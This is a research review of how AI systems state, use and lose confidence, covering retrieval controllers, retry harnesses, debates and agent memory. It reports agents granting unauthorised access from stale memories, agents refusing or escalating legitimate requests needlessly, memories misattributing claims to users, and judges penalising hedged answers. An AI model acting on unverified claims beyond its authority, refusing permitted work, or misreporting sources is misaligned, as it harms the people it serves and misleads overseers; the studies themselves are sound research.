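Outside the laboratory, people seldom get this kind of feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The consequences of bad advice may come late or have several possible causes. A patient who takes too little of an antibiotic and stays ill could blame the infection, and one who recovers anyway will never learn that the dose was wrong.

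Stated confidence also affects which answers users get feedback on, so overconfidence can go undetected for as long as users skip checks because of it. Suppose a user accepts every answer stated at 96% confidence and checks every answer stated at 60%, but the first kind is right 70% of the time and the second 90%. Over 100 answers of each kind, the user accepts 30 errors without noticing any of them and finds that 90 of the 100 checked answers are right. The user would conclude that the chatbot is too cautious, although its high-confidence answers contain three times as many errors as its low-confidence ones.

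Rejecting answers unchecked has a similar effect, because the user never learns which of them were right. *Humble Machines* (2022) discusses the same difficulty in AI systems that decide which people to trust. If a system never trusts anyone below some threshold, it gets no data on which of them would have deserved trust. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The paper's remedy is to make some decisions at random for people near the threshold.

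A chatbot user could do something similar by occasionally checking answers that seem safe. If answers given with 96% confidence are right only 70% of the time, ten checks chosen at random will turn up two or more errors about 85% of the time. If the answers are right 96% of the time, this will happen only about 6% of the time. Ten checks could therefore reveal serious overconfidence, but not a gap of a few percentage points.

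### Correcting for a known bias

Miscalibration may do little harm once users know about it. Someone who knows that a chatbot's confidence figures run ten points too high can subtract ten. The dot experiment supports this when the bias is steady and feedback is constant. A developer can also make the correction automatically (see the earlier section on the cost of checking).

Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from its stated confidence can fail if the bias varies between questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but that their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. Suppose half of a user's questions are easy, with 91% confidence and 98% accuracy, and half are hard, with 85% confidence and 60% accuracy, which gives the same averages. A user who subtracts nine points from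 every answer's confidence gets 82% for the easy questions and 76% for the hard ones. If an error is as bad as having to do four checks, the user should check answers below 75%, and so checks none of them, even though the hard ones are wrong 40% of the time.

Knowing that a system's stated confidence is biased can also make people trust its answers less. In the second photograph experiment, participants who knew that the AI system was overconfident followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and they were no more accurate than those who didn't know. They trusted its suggestions less, although these were as accurate as before.

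The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But participants with the underconfident system read a similarly exaggerated example of underconfidence, which should have made them accept more advice, and their behaviour hardly changed. It seems easier to persuade people that a confidence score is unreliable than to get them to use a corrected version of it.

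The Worker's hedges in the puzzle study barely distinguished right placements from wrong ones. No such correction would have made them useful, and a user who knew this could only have ignored them.

### Whether confidence should err on the low side

If some miscalibration is unavoidable, a developer might prefer a chatbot to understate its confidence. A needless check usually does less harm than an undetected error, and confident errors seem to damage trust more, as Warren and colleagues also found. In the betting experiment, another group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their later bets fell much less than those of people who had seen five confident errors.

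However, they later earned only 4.2 cents per answer, nearly as little as the 4.0 cents earned after confident errors and below the 5.2 cents earned with no miscalibration. The photograph experiment also found similar losses from overconfidence and underconfidence. Participants in both studies could not check answers they doubted, so the results are evidence against understating confidence mainly where people reject doubtful answers instead of looking them up.

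Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, recommend nearly the opposite. In four tasks using images, text and tables, showing an AI system as more confident than it was could improve people's final decisions. Exaggeration could help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the study didn't follow the effects of miscalibration over time. The dot experiment suggests that users who see the results would learn to correct for both exaggerated confidence and excessive caution. By the end of it, participants with the underconfident system were reading a stated 40% as about an 80% chance of being right.

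A common objection to cautious wording is that people start to ignore constant warnings, as operators sometimes do with alarms. Rathi's study offers some evidence for this. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese replies, a far higher share than in English, and the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. But they also relied more on strongly worded replies in Japanese, so the frequency of hedging can't fully explain the difference.

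Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, the most cautious response a system can give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, they had 599 people evaluate 18 responses from a system that refused often, occasionally or never. Participants didn't rate the system's answers as more accurate when it refused other questions. They were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Explanations made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare.

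None of these studies shows that people who see constant hedges stop checking, and in the alarm experiments people mostly kept checking unreliable alarms when they could. Understating confidence also doesn't help a user who has time for only a few checks choose which answers to check, because lowering every figure by ten points leaves the answers in the same order.

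## How language models use confidence to search, retry or accept an answer

A chatbot or agent with search access can do some of the checking for its user. Its developer can have it score each draft answer for confidence, using any of the methods described earlier, and search for more evidence when the score is low.

### The control loop

Suppose a developer builds an assistant for questions about medicines. The language model drafts an answer from memory, and a program around it, the controller, gets a confidence score for the draft. If the score is 80% or more, the controller sends the draft to the user. If it is lower, the controller retrieves the medicine's leaflet and the model uses it to write a new draft. If the new draft also scores below 80%, the controller can ask the model to try again or pass the question to a stronger model. The controller needs a limit on the number of rounds,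 since for some questions no draft will ever reach 80%.

In other systems there is no controller, and the model itself decides when to call a search tool.

An overconfident score can prevent the search that would have corrected the answer. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions about rare drugs, and its drafts are right 55% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with the drug's leaflet. If it scores each draft from memory at 55%, which matches its accuracy, the controller retrieves the leaflet every time and the user gets 5 wrong answers. If it scores them at 85%, the controller retrieves nothing and the user gets 45 wrong answers. These errors go unnoticed, as they do when a user skips checks.

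The developer could raise the threshold to 90%, but the assistant would then look up many answers that really are 85% likely to be right. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) examined this trade-off on two sets of questions, using a score based on token probabilities. As the threshold let more questions skip retrieval, accuracy on those questions fell steadily.

### Retrieving on demand or every time

One alternative to this loop is to retrieve documents for every question. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using a model with 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer.

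| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve when unsure | Retrievals per question when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

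Retrieving when unsure clearly helped on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many of the answers and irrelevant documents could mislead it. On four of the other datasets, the system retrieved for nearly every question, so its score could hardly differ much from that of a system that always retrieved. Most of the gains are also small enough to be luck. A difference of 0.4 points is two questions out of 500, and the scores for retrieving when unsure come from whichever of 27 uncertainty measures did best on each dataset.

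The loop adds computation because the system has to write a draft before scoring it, even for questions it then sends to retrieval. On HotpotQA, the system in the table avoided about 1% of retrievals but ran the language model twice per question instead of once.

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) found much the same with newer commercial models. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, confidence-triggered retrieval was reliably better than always retrieving in two and reliably worse in one, with no reliable difference in the other 15. Using confidence reduced the number of retrieved passages by 20.4%, but asking the models for their confidence increased the total text they processed by 28.2%.

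Confidence is more useful when a system can't retrieve passages for every question. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) limited systems to an average of half a passage per question, so some questions got none. Using confidence to choose those questions beat the best simple policy in all seven main settings, by 1 to 7.5 percentage points. A low score indicates that the model may not know the answer, but it doesn't show how hard the answer will be to find. Confidence was little better than chance at identifying which questions needed five passages instead of one.

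### Confidence after a search

When a controller scores a new draft after a search, the search may have made that score less trustworthy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for its confidence with and without tools. The tools were web-style search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better.

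| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search returns something plausible whether or not it answers the question, while code can fail visibly. An 80% confidence threshold would have let through most of these wrong answers with either tool. Rewarding search agents for calibrated confidence during training lowered calibration error by up to 68%. The researchers ran the comparison in the table on only one small model.

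An agent can be well calibrated at each step of a long task but not over the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent has a well-calibrated confidence of 90% in each. It gets both steps right 90% of the time if its mistakes always occur together, but only 80% of the time if they never do. The confidence scores for the individual steps can't distinguish these cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

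The confidence score may not reach the part of the system that needs it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a web-search agent that might have low confidence in its query or the snippets it found, but passes only a final answer to the next component, which then has no reason to search again.

### A harness for retries

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026), Cao, Qin and colleagues describe a controller that uses confidence to decide when a model should retry a problem. They call it a metacognitive harness and base it on Nelson and Narens's division between monitoring and control.

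The model first reads the problem and gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether it feels it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation at this stage. The model then solves the problem and scores its confidence in the solution. Cao and colleagues call the two scores a feeling of knowing and a judgement of learning, although psychologists usually use the second term for predictions of later recall.

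The researchers gave each model 100 practice problems and fitted a curve that uses both scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. The harness uses this curve, rather than a fixed threshold for either score, to determine whether an answer is reliable enough to accept. Otherwise, it requests another attempt.

On a retry, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons for doubt, along with an instruction to try a different method. The prompt leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that models seldom recover from a poor start, which lowers their performance by nearly 20%.

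If there are several attempts, a separate model call chooses one. It is given the reasoning and answers in random order, without the confidence scores, and can't write a new answer. The researchers hid the scores because they varied much more between problems (standard deviation 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (median standard deviation 0.048). In a test on 100 problems, choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave 44% accuracy, the same as making a single attempt.

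Cao and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 problems from three benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert academic questions (HLE-Verified), from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming (LiveCodeBench v6), and from 36.1% to 41.1% on visual reasoning (R-Bench-V). The next table combines the results from all three benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
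|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise the first answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Always make four attempts, then combine them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than always making four attempts and cost little more than half as much. It also beat the top entries on the benchmarks' public leaderboards as of April 2026, but some of those entries were much older models, and Sonnet 4.6 had already beaten the top R-Bench-V entries without the harness.

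It is less clear how much of the gain came from using confidence, because the harness also differs from the four-attempt method in what it shows the model before a retry and in how it picks the final answer. In a closer comparison on 100 problems, a single attempt scored 44.0%, the harness scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. With so few problems, the 1.3-point gap between the harness and random retries could easily be due to chance.

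The evidence is stronger that the scores helped the harness choose when to stop. The first attempts it accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. But nearly a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong, and the harness never retried them. The same weakness appears when the evaluation problems are grouped by the model's confidence after its first attempt.

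| Confidence after the first attempt | Accuracy with one attempt | Accuracy with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

All the improvement came on problems where the model had expressed some doubt. A third of its high-confidence answers were wrong, and the harness did not reduce that share.

A retry is a limited check. Solving an equation by another method can expose a mistake, but if the model never learned a drug's maximum dose, answering again from memory adds no evidence.

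### Whether models act on confidence by default

The first of the two claims in the paper's title is that models know when they know. This is roughly right for most of the nine models Cao and colleagues tested, if it means that higher confidence scores went with more right answers. Far fewer models gave scores that a controller could use as probabilities. For GPT-OSS, confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.87 but a calibration error of 0.41. Only Sonnet 4.6 passed all the researchers' tests of discrimination and calibration.

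The evidence for the second claim, that models don't act on this knowledge, is weaker. Cao and colleagues tested whether models reasoned for longer when their confidence was low, and found no consistent pattern. But the models gave their confidence scores after solving each problem, so the scores couldn't have guided their reasoning. Anthropic's models did often reason for less time when their confidence was high, as expected if they were acting on it. The models also had no chance to search, decline or start again, so the test couldn't show whether they would have done so when unsure.

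When models have an option other than answering, their confidence affects whether they take it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

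To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was choosing. They found the pattern of activations that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, and added or subtracted it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

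However, the prompt encouraged abstaining by telling the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

GPT-4o's choices about which questions to answer also only loosely followed its confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% of all questions. Its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves, more than 90% of the highest-scoring 43% of answers should have been right. A controller that applied a threshold to those scores would probably have chosen which questions to answer much better than the model did.

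A model may also respond that it lacks the information to answer, yet not search for it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models a search tool and asked them about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of these questions, but on only 1% of general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of the 191 news questions, and on 90 of those 152 it chose "not enough information". It was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it did search.

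The wording of the questions explains some of this. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse on those without one. The models' instructions also differed. Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a coding mistake kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction.

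You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested whether models weigh confidence against the cost of getting help. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or from an expert, and consulting the expert cost some points. If z is the model's confidence, a the expert's accuracy and c the cost, the model should consult the expert when

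z < a − c.

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and can ask an expert who is right 80% of the time. If asking deducts 0.1 points, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 70%. If asking deducts 1.5 points, it should never ask, because even a right answer from the expert leaves it with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0.

All seven models in the main experiment asked the expert for help more often when their confidence was lower. But at a cost of 1.5, they still asked on between 20.8% and 94.1% of questions. The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the rate of asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the rate changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 points. You et al. had turned off the models' reasoning, which may have made the calculations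 harder. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked on more than half of the questions at the highest cost, while others seldom asked.

In a separate test with eight models and trivia questions, the researchers had a controller, instead of the models, use the formula to choose between each model's answer and a stronger model's. This raised the average score by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The controller did just as well when it used a single accuracy figure for each model in place of the model's confidence on each question, so nearly all the gain came from weighing the cost properly rather than from knowing which questions the model would get wrong. Training three of the models to make the choice themselves also reduced their losses, but made them less consistent between offers of equal value.

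These results suggest that the paper's title is half right. Models act on their confidence when a prompt gives them a way to do so, but they are often bad at choosing the most useful action or noticing when an action's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

A model that reviews a draft can usually see the draft and knows who wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how this affects a model's willingness to change the answer. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave each model advice supposedly from another model, along with that adviser's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They varied whether the model could see its first answer when making the final choice.

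When advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma 3 12B switched answers 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With no advice, it never switched from a visible answer. Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence, even though this added no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their own visible answers.

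The model gave too much weight to disagreement as well. If p is its confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, then after the adviser disagrees its confidence should be

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives a different one, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. But on average, conflicting advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have when Gemma's answer was hidden. A fall of that size would leave the model in this example 37% sure, and it would switch. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence rose by about the right amount.

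Gemma switched its answer more than half the time when an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with it, unless Gemma's initial confidence was above about 77%. Such an adviser is no better than a coin flip, so its advice shouldn't change anyone's mind.

The adviser in these experiments was fictional and the model couldn't look up the city, so they measure changes of answer made without any checking. A user who objects to the dose a chatbot gives and sees it change the number may think it has reconsidered the evidence, when it may only have reacted to the objection. A developer could reduce the opposite problem, a model keeping its original answer despite good reason to change it, by presenting a draft for review as another model's work, but the reviewing model would still need the medicine's leaflet to check the dose.

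### Hedged answers and model judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers or to choose between several attempts. If the judge marks down hedged answers, it may choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one hedged with "probably". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges were biased against such wording. Human judges were almost unaffected by it. They were 87.3% accurate on answers without hedges and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. The model judges were from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

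This bias could also undo some improvements in model calibration. If a developer trains a chatbot using a judge that gives higher scores to unhedged answers, the chatbot learns to leave out the doubts that might have prompted a user to check.

### Confidence in debates between models

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Some developers also show the models confidence scores for those answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) prompts each model to pay special attention to the others' scores and to evaluate an answer further if its score is low. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has models rate their answers from 0 to 10, and trains them to give calibrated ratings and to make good use of the ratings they read.

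That training matters because one overconfident model can sway the result. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently. Two say yes with 60% confidence and one says no with 90%. If the scores are calibrated, the odds in favour of no are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 4,

or an 80% probability, so the single confident model should outweigh the other two. If that model is really right only 60% of the time, the probability of no falls to 40%, and the group should have followed the majority. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is worth less than this calculation assumes.

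*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from debate between models were unstable and came more from combining the answers than from exchanging arguments. It also describes systems that use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. Like the retrieval loop, such a system misses confident errors, because it skips the debate when the models are confidently wrong.

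A debating model that follows the instruction to evaluate a doubtful answer further may only reread the other model's reasoning. If the models have no search tool or other source, the group can change its answer and become more confident in it without consulting new evidence.

### Finding evidence and using it

An agent that searches can still fail to correct a mistaken answer, because it has to find the relevant document, open it and accept what it says. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated these steps by giving ten models questions about invented people and events, with a small collection of documents to search. In one experiment, the user sometimes suggested a wrong answer at the start, without a confidence score.

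The wrong suggestion did not mislead Opus 5, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points. The share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Sol's searches found any document against the suggestion fell by 41 points, apparently because the agent searched in ways that missed the evidence it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found such documents as often as before, but their accuracy still fell by 15 and 21 points.

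Another experiment varied which document appeared at the top of the search results. When a misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the document containing the right answer, and in 43% of the trials where it didn't. A prompt or controller that made Opus 5 open more documents might have been enough to prevent these errors. MiniMax M2.5, however, gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the document containing the right answer.

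Xiao and Yu also told agents to look for evidence against the suggestion or to read both sides. Sometimes the agents opened more of the opposing documents and became less accurate, and sometimes they became more accurate while opening about as many as before.

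## Which stored memories AI agents re-check

An agent that retrieves a stored memory may be able to check the original record before acting. Whether it checks could depend on how certain the memory's wording is, and memory systems often store a remark in more certain terms than the original, as in the earlier example of "User takes 500 mg". If the doctor later changes the dose and nobody tells the agent, the memory will be wrong, with nothing in its wording to show that it might be.

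### From remark to stored fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tracks such remarks through mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. In the test conversations, someone mentions early on that a colleague called Alice is an administrator, before the conversation moves on. Alice later loses that role and is allowed only to view files. An access-control agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the stored memory and decides whether to grant Alice's requests.

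When the conversation included the change to Alice's role, both products updated the memory, and the agent made no unauthorised grants in 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator, with nothing to mark it as out of date. The agent then made 11 unauthorised grants in 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem, although nobody in these conversations was trying to mislead it.

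The choice of extraction model made little difference. Kwon tried four models inside mem0, and each removed the hedge in at least four of five tests. Zep, a product that keeps facts in a graph and revises them over time, stored the claim as unhedged fact for none of 12 people when the hedge was "probably", but for 11 of the 12 when it was "rumor has it".

Memories written from casual talk seem to lose the signs of how well supported a claim was most often. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an analysis in which 55% of memories written from conversational hearsay lost these signs, compared with 7% of those written from business email.

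In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a related loss in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in where a claim came from. In one version the user made the claim, and in the other the assistant or a tool made it and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories made it look as if the user had made or approved claims that they hadn't.

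On average, the models stored 17.8% of those claims without the limits stated in the source, stored 8.2% with the limits intact, and left out the other 74.0%. More than two-thirds of the claims they stored had therefore lost those limits. The one combination with no such failures had stored none of the claims.

Rewriting can also weaken a statement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that when agents hand work to one another, firm requirements turn into caveats or optional checks, even while the problem behind them is still visible.

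### Flat, attributed and hedged wording

Kwon tested which part of the rewriting matters by putting claims about Alice directly into the agent's prompt and varying only the wording. Every version stated or implied that she was an administrator, but she could only view files. The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
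|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| From the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mix of requests determines the 81%, which is effectively the maximum. Naming a source made a clear difference only for Haiku 4.5, and an official source was no more persuasive than none. "A user states" and "a user thinks" name the same source, but only "a user thinks" expresses doubt, and with that wording there were no wrong grants.

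Some hedges had little effect on whether models granted requests. When the memory listed Alice as "reportedly" an administrator, four models granted as many requests as they did when her role was stated as fact, and Llama granted 68%. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the hedge when explaining why they granted these requests. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of its 19 explanations, sometimes noting that nobody had verified the role, so a model can apparently identify that a memory needs checking and still act on it without checking.

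Kwon also tried a false memory that Alice could only view files, although she was really an administrator. When the memory was stated as fact, all three models tested refused every legitimate request, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes. When it included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet 4.6 and Llama passed the request to a person instead.

These scenarios were small and artificial, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents make such mistakes. Three of the five models date from 2024. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, was much better at discounting hearsay and granted only 5% of requests based on it. The agents could only grant a request, deny it or pass the decision on. They had no record to open, so the results measure whether they relied on a memory, not whether they would have checked it.

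### Keeping the doubt in the memory

Most of these models responded to at least some hedges, so an obvious remedy is to stop removing them. When Kwon instructed the extraction model to preserve how sure the speaker had been, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident remarks were still stored as confident, and the agent still used them correctly.

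Memory systems compress their notes repeatedly, so a hedge kept in the first rewriting may be lost in the next. *FACTWASH* describes a program that compares each new memory with its source and flags missing attributions or strengthened claims. In a pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon had a model restore the doubt in flagged notes. It repaired eight of ten, but it added the doubt as a remark in brackets, which the next compression removed, so the final result didn't change for any of them.

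Kwon then compared bracketed remarks with labelled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Kwon wrote each of 60 claims both ways and had a model compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt was kept 30.3% of the time in a field and 14.4% in brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help.

Even with the better format, Haiku lost the doubt most of the time, though often because it dropped the whole claim. At 25 words, Haiku stored as plain facts 11% of the claims with fields and 28% of those with brackets. Dropping a claim keeps it from misleading the agent but also leaves the agent unable to use it.

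### Warning labels and second sources

A developer who can't change how memories are written might add a warning when the agent reads them. Kwon tested two such warnings. One was a passive "unverified" tag, meaning that nobody had kept the supporting evidence or confirmed the claim. The other was a statement that the memory must not be trusted, with an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it.

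The tag's effect varied widely by model. Without it, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests in this test. The last column comes from a separate test in which the memory was correct, so escalating was unnecessary.

| Model | Wrong grants with "unverified" tag | Needless escalations with tag, memory correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
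| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The models that heeded the tag also escalated many decisions they could have made correctly. The tag appeared on both correct and incorrect memories, so it couldn't help an agent tell them apart. Kwon thinks the tag was weak because it sat beside a claim that still sounded certain, and recommends rewording the claim. But the phrase "recorded but never verified" had almost eliminated wrong grants in the wording test, so small changes in phrasing or set-up seem to have a large effect.

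The "do not trust" instruction eliminated wrong grants in all five models. It also made every model escalate every request when the memory was correct, which made the memory useless.

Kwon solved the problem in three of the models by giving them an entry from a reliable staff directory as well as the memory. They made the right decision on all 30 requests in which the two sources disagreed, with no escalations, and they also granted legitimate requests when the two agreed. The "do not trust" instruction was unnecessary, since the agents followed the directory even when the memory was a flat statement. However, Kwon supplied the directory entry and guaranteed that it was right, so the test shows that agents can use a second source but not whether they would look for one.

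Zhan and colleagues tested similar remedies on seven newer models. Each model received a memory and a task that needed it. The original source entitled the agent to act on the claim in half the cases.

| What came with the memory | Acted when not entitled to | Acted correctly when entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| General warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
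| Correct source label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Correct label and source description | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning roughly halved both kinds of action, much as Kwon's instruction stopped agents from using good memories as well as bad ones. The labels worked far better because they distinguished between memories, marking each claim as authorised by the user, only attested, or unendorsed. They indicate what an agent may do with a claim, not how likely it is to be true. If Alice had supplied the memory about her role, for example, it would be authorised but still out of date.

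### Two checks for six memories

In Nakayashiki's experiments, unlike Kwon's, agents could open some of the records behind their memories, but not all. An agent inherits six one-line memories about a business with falling figures. One is a warning that a targeted discount drove customers away and that the company should not use it again. The agent chooses two memories to check and receives their source records. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent must decide what to do.

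Agents opened the discount's record in 20.1% of episodes. When the memory kept the discount's good results but left out the loss of customers and the ban, they opened it in 66.9%. Choosing two memories at random would open it in 33% of episodes, so the stated ban made agents less likely than chance to check the record behind it.

Removing the ban changed both the memory's content and how final it seemed, so the experiments don't establish whether agents skipped checking the ban because it sounded settled. They may have skipped it because an agent that doesn't plan to offer a discount has no obvious reason to investigate a ban on discounts. Without the ban, the discount looks like a promising option, and its record is worth reading. This explanation would fit Nakayashiki's earlier finding that agents mostly check the memories that support their current plan.

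In some episodes, the memory still stated the ban after a newer record had withdrawn it. The agents followed the outdated memory 77.3% of the time. Agents that chose to open the record made the right decision in all 32 cases, while those that didn't open it were right in 2 of 118.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two records each agent had chosen with the record about the discount. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 points, with no additional checks. In a later run, replacing a chosen record with another one at random raised correct decisions by 7 points, which could be chance. The main result also held for ten more models, whose correct decisions rose from 37% to 99%.

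Developers couldn't use this replacement in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which memory is critical, but it shows how much the agents lost by choosing badly. It also depended on an unusually helpful archive, which returned the old and new records together and marked which was current. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* cites a benchmark of invalidated memories by Chao and colleagues (2026), on which the best model was only 55.2% accurate even when given the updated evidence.

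The 74-point gain also applies only when the ban is out of date. When the ban was still valid, redirecting the check changed the share of correct decisions by less than a point. If 5% of such bans were out of date, redirecting a check would raise that share by about 4 points (0.05 × 74 + 0.95 × 0.7), before subtracting whatever the displaced check might have found. Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often bans go out of date in practice, and doesn't argue that the agents' choices were irrational.

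The agents did check the ban when they had enough checks to spare.

| Checks allowed | Opened the discount's record | Expected if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

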